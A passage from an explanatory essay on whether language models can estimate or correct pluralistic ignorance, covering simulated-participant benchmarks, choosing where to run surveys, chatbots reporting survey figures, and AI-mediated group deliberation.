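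Simulated participants in general do much worse on a stricter measure. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 classic experiments, including the Princeton one, and tested whether data from simulated participants led to the same statistical conclusions as the human data. The best of ten models scored 0.53 out of 1, and the average was about 0.40. Most of the effects that were strong in people were not strong in the simulations.

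The language models usually recognized the experiments, so unfamiliarity with the findings was not the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models answer as the expected participant would, while real samples contain many different people. This weakness matters particularly for pluralistic ignorance, which depends on differences between people. For example, in the threshold models, one person with a slightly different threshold can determine whether a whole office goes home at six.

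### Finding the largest gaps

The most modest use of these models is to decide where to run surveys. Powdthavee and Geiger propose having models predict perception gaps for many countries or topics, then spending survey money where the predicted gap is large or the prediction is uncertain. An error of five points is small enough for this when gaps differ as much as the climate gap did between Guinea (44 points) and Thailand (12 points).

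But that accuracy required a survey of private willingness, and researchers who are already running one can ask people to guess about others at little extra cost. Without a survey, a model has to estimate both private attitudes and perceived norms. If it were eight points too high on one and eight too low on the other, its estimate of the gap between them would be off by 16 points, enough to make Thailand's gap look like Germany's, which was 28. Models are also least accurate in the poorer countries where surveys are scarcest.

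National estimates can also hide regional differences. Powdthavee and Geiger cite earlier work in which gaps on American climate policy ranged from about 10 to over 30 points across regions. They did not test whether campaigns would choose better targets using models' estimates than using expert judgment. Norm correction has also had mixed results, so a large gap is not always worth closing.

### Telling a user what others think

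A chatbot could also correct misperceptions one user at a time, at almost no cost. If the husband asks what other men think, it could tell him that 82 percent of young married Saudi men in a national survey agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. It could add the survey's date and that most of the men surveyed had underestimated this support.

To correct misperceptions well, a model has to report a real survey rather than a plausible guess. In the 90-society study, the models always gave an estimate, but the estimates understated what was distinctive about each country. Where there is no survey, the useful answer is that nobody has measured opinion on the subject. A model that instead inferred approval from common behavior would make the same mistake that produces pluralistic ignorance.

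The husband probably cares what his brothers and neighbors think, which no survey covers, and a national figure may mislead him if his relatives are unusually conservative. A careful answer would specify whom the figure describes and might include ways to find out what the people around him think, such as asking one of them in private.

Even an accurate answer reaches only one person, whereas the San Diego poll probably worked because it was public. The husband may learn that most men agree with him and still expect them to behave as before, because they have not read the answer.

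None of these studies measured people's beliefs about others after they consulted a model, so there is no direct evidence that a chatbot's answers make those beliefs more or less accurate. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could survey a group's private attitudes, have its members guess the result, and then randomly assign them to ask a chatbot that can look up the survey, ask one that cannot, or read the figure on a page. A second round of guesses would show whether either chatbot made people more accurate, and whether it did better than the plain figure. Researchers could also record what people did afterward, as in Riyadh, to see whether any correction changed their behavior.

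### Deliberation with an AI mediator

A group can also learn its members' views by discussing them, but discussion often fails under pluralistic ignorance because people say what they think others want to hear. An AI mediator could avoid this problem by collecting opinions privately first.

In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues asked participants to write down their opinions on a social or political question. A language model used these opinions to draft a statement that the group might agree on, then revised it after participants criticized it. The 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge, and the results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

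These findings concern what participants thought of the statements and the issues. They do not show whether participants had misjudged one another beforehand or judged one another better afterward. Convergence does not show this either, because it is a change in people's own views. If most of a group privately favors a change, members need to learn that they are the majority. A compromise statement might even hide this, since it expresses what members have in common and leaves out how many wanted more.

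A mediator could instead ask each member for a private view and a guess about the others' views, then show the group the distribution of both. For a yes-or-no question, an anonymous vote can do this without AI, and the charts in Riyadh showed little more than the results of such a vote. A language model would be most useful where people answer in their own words, or where a group is too large to read all the answers, because it could sort hundreds of replies into a few positions and count them. Someone would need to check its summary against the replies. If the model merged a minority's objection into the majority view, the group would have a new misperception that appeared to come from a neutral source.
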